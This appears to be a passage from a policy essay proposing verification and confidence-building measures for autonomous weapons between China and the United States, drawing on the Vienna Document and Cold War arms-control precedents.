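Participants in these talks cannot commit their governments or disclose military records, so their agreements don't prove anything about the PLA or the Pentagon. But they can draft text that officials later adopt. Brookings has stayed close to the official process, with a public event on 23 November about the dialogue and the incident channel (Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026)).

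### How Europe moved from notices to inspections

European governments took more than a decade to move from voluntary measures to inspections that the host could not refuse. In 1975, NATO members, the Soviet bloc and neutral states agreed in Helsinki to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, but inviting observers was optional. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000, made observers compulsory at larger exercises, and gave each state a right to inspect. American officers used that right the next year to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

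The current version, the Vienna Document, was last updated in 2011 and applies to the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It is politically binding but is not a treaty. China does not take part, but its 1996 border agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states also uses 15 December as the date for the annual exchange of data. The right-hand column below adapts the main rules to autonomous weapons, with invented numbers.

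| Measure | Vienna Document | Possible version for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Annual data | Each state reports its units, their locations and their major weapons | Each side reports which types of armed drone have an autonomous mode and how many it has |
| Notice of exercises | 42 days, if at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks take part | 42 days, if at least 40 armed drones fly together |
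| Observers | The host invites them at 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | The host invites them at 100 armed drones |
| Inspections | Up to three a year in each state, each lasting up to 48 hours | One a year, at an exercise the visitors choose from the notified list |
| New weapons | A demonstration within a year of the first deployment | A demonstration of how an operator approves and recalls a new drone |
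| Unusual activity | An explanation within 48 hours | The same |

The drone thresholds should depend on the number of armed drones in the air, regardless of their mode, because satellites and observers can count drones but cannot see their software settings. A notification threshold of 100 would not apply to a launch of all 96 drones that one of China's Atlas command vehicles can control, while a threshold of 40 would cover even the 48 drones from a single launch vehicle.

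Armies can exploit any threshold. Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just under the level that would have required them to invite observers, but Western governments thought the real number was several times higher. Russia has also held many snap exercises, which need no advance notice if the troops themselves receive none. A drone unit could stay under the threshold by flying 39 drones in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, so the rule would have to count all flights by one unit over several days.

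The Vienna Document did not prevent a war either. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering near Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours and invaded later that month. The refusal was still useful because it showed other governments that Russia had broken its promise to explain such activity, which is harder to dismiss than a satellite photograph.

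### Measures that need no visits

Most of the Vienna rules concern things that armies can count, such as tanks. Ioana Puscas, who has studied confidence-building measures for AI at UNIDIR, began in 2022 by mapping the risks that AI creates, so that governments could design measures for each. Counting equipment doesn't capture some of those risks, such as a system behaving unpredictably in new surroundings, so governments would have to exchange information about practices and failures.

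Negotiators could start by testing their definitions on cases. Each side would privately answer the same 20 questions, and then they would compare answers to find the disagreements they need to work on. One question might be, "An officer selects a column of tanks and the drone chooses which tank to hit. Is a human in control?" Another might concern a drone that has lost its radio link. A glossary would reveal fewer disagreements, since both sides can accept a phrase like "appropriate human involvement" without agreeing on which weapons meet it.

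Countries would need to define narrowly which incidents they must report. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. A version for autonomous weapons might cover any armed drone that attacks something no person selected, ignores a stop command or crosses an international border by mistake. The country that owns the drone would report when and where the incident happened and whether the danger was over. It could leave out the cause, because that might show an enemy how to make the drone fail again.

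The case for reporting is strongest near a border or at sea, where the other side will notice the drone anyway. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical fault for an attack. A prompt message could prevent that mistake, but it could also be false, since a government that had launched a deliberate probe would have good reason to call it a malfunction.

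China and the United States could show each other how they review the legality of weapons without revealing any real weapon. Lawyers from each country could review the same fictional drone, with the same fictional test results, and share their reasoning. This would show whether both sides ask about jamming, software updates and civilian vehicles, but not whether the PLA or the Pentagon asks those questions about its own drones.

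Inviting observers is more sensitive, but the American and Chinese militaries have some precedent for it. In 2014 they signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, with voluntary arrangements for observing exercises. The same year, China took part for the first time in RIMPAC, a large American-led naval exercise near Hawaii, but it also sent an uninvited intelligence ship to watch. Each side would expect the other's observers at a drone exercise to collect whatever intelligence they could.

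### Four possible operators

**A bilateral commission** would need agreement only from Beijing and Washington, and it could start with a few officials and a confidential agenda. Its information would come from what the two governments chose to exchange and from any visits they negotiated. Since each government would have a veto, a dispute would end in settlement, stalemate or withdrawal.

Cold War treaties have produced examples of each. American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Washington complained that it violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The two countries argued about it for years, partly in their standing commission, before Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The INF Treaty's commission did not resolve a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Japan, India and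 other neighbours of China would also learn only what Washington and Beijing chose to tell them.

A **treaty body** modelled on the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, would have its own staff and a right to enter declared sites. Governments that trust neither Beijing nor Washington would take its findings seriously. But dozens of states would have to agree on the rules first, and the CCW's expert group has until the end of 2028 just to draft an instrument that may not be binding.

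Such a body settles disputes by vote. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights because it had used chemical weapons, although China and Russia voted against the suspension. China likes the universality of large treaties, but it would probably demand a veto before letting such a body judge the PLA, and the United States might demand one too.

An intermediary, perhaps an institute in Switzerland or Singapore, would store only hashes of each military's records, as Altmann suggested for exercises. It would have no access to bases and would see only the records it asked for. Those records could be picked at random using secret numbers that both governments submitted and then revealed together, so that neither government nor the intermediary controlled the choice.

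This operator needs less trust than the others because it knows so little, but that also limits what it could settle. It could report that a record matched its hash, did not match or never arrived. It could not explain a mismatch or a missing record, or tell whether an army had left an attack out of the log altogether. Another body, most likely a bilateral commission, would have to decide how to respond.

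**A treaty among willing states.** In November 2006 the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway invited interested governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 107 of them adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. China, Russia and the United States have never joined. The convention has no inspectors. Members report every year and can ask each other for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the members discuss it at a meeting.

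The members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, which is an achievement, but they could not bind countries outside it. The United States, which never joined, sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania, worried about Russia, left the convention in March 2025.

The 70 CCW parties that wanted to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons could likewise make a treaty among themselves. It would give them no information about the PLA, but they could fit sealed recorders to their own drones, inspect one another and publish the results. China and the United States both say or imply that rules on military AI are too hard to verify. That would be much harder to argue if a verification system were working in a few medium-sized armies.

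A bilateral commission supported by a hash-holder looks like the most realistic start for China and the United States, because it avoids both the long negotiation and the hostile votes. Its great weakness is that it would be only as durable as relations between the two governments.

### "No major military action by AI alone"

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting is a useful test case for such a commission, although China has not confirmed it in writing. According to AsiaOne, he said competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. All the numbers below are invented.

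The commission would first have to define "major". A workable definition might cover any operation in which one headquarters launches 20 or more weapons within 24 hours. It would also cover an attack of any size on a crewed warship, a satellite, a command centre or nuclear forces, since a single missile can sink a warship with thousands of people on board. Defences against incoming missiles would be exempt. The definition would also have to leave out cyberattacks, which nobody can count in this way. This would be a serious gap, because an AI system could do great damage without firing anything.

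"By AI alone" needs a definition too. Suppose a general signs a plan in January that lets software start the operation whenever certain conditions arise, and the software does so in June. A human approved the plan, but no human decided to start the operation in June. The rule could require an authorised officer to approve each operation within the 24 hours before the first launch, and to set its area, types of target and end time. This would not require anyone to approve individual targets. The strike on the school in Minab would have complied if an officer had approved the wave of attacks it belonged to.

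Each side would declare its missile launchers, its drone launch and command vehicles, and the headquarters that can order them to fire. As an illustration, each might declare 40 headquarters. The arrangement would not cover nuclear forces, which fall under the separate promise made in Lima.

The evidence would be a sealed record from each headquarters, containing the software's proposal, the officer's identity, the approval and the time of the first launch. The hash-holder would receive one combined hash a day. In peacetime there would be no major operations to examine, so the records would come from exercises large enough to meet the definition.

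If each side held 120 such exercises a year, the hash-holder could draw 40 of them for audit. Should six of the 120 have started without a valid approval, the chance of finding at least one would be about 92%:

*1 − (114! × 80!) / (74! × 120!) ≈ 0.92*

If there were only one violation in the year, the chance would fall to one in three. In a real war, there might be few enough major operations to audit them all months later, if both governments still cooperated.

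Any major operation, real or simulated, that began before an authorised officer had approved it would be a breach. Because equipment can fail, the owner would have 30 days to explain a missing record or mismatched hash to the commission. Three unexplained cases from one headquarters in a year would also count as a breach.

**The list of systems fails first**, because nobody can count the programs able to send launchers an order. Inspectors can count the launchers themselves, and negotiators can settle a definition by choosing numbers, even if they argue about them for years. If the PLA or the Pentagon kept a second command program on an undeclared server, audits of the 40 declared headquarters would still come back clean, and the 92% figure would be meaningless.

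The commission could move the record from the headquarters to the launcher, because every order to fire has to reach a launcher, whichever computer sent it. A sealed circuit there, like the one for drones, could prevent firing without a fresh code from an authorised officer. This would fix the problem with the list but make the evidence harder to obtain, because thousands of launchers would need a device that their owner cannot fool, and nobody has demonstrated one. Commanders would also worry that the device might block a legitimate order in wartime.

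A much smaller version is possible now. Each side could tell the other which ranks may authorise a major operation, give notice of large drone exercises, and let observers watch the software stop and wait for the officer. The observers would learn that the procedure exists and that at least one crew follows it.

The measures below run roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Measure | What it could prove | What it would expose | How ready it is |
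|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers to test cases | Whether both sides mean the same thing by human control | Almost nothing | Could start now |
| Joint review of a fictional weapon | Which questions each side's reviewers know to ask | Almost nothing | Could start now |
| Incident channel | Nothing by itself, though a false report might later come to light | That a system failed, and roughly where | Agreed in September 2026, without public rules |
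| Notice of large drone exercises | That declared exercises match what satellites see | Training schedules and the size of units | Could start once the two sides set a threshold |
| Invited observers | That one crew followed the procedure on one day | Tactics, radio signals and some drone performance | Possible now, but American law may limit what PLA officers can see |
| Hashes of exercise records | That nobody changed a record after sealing it | Little at first, more when auditors open a record | Hashing is routine, but the sealed recorder needs a prototype |
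| Audits of real attacks | That an authorised person gave the order, if the log is complete | Targets, sensors and working methods, after a delay | No field test so far |
| Approval devices on launchers | That no launch took place without an officer's code, if nobody bypassed the device | The design of the firing circuit and perhaps the radio link | A concept only |
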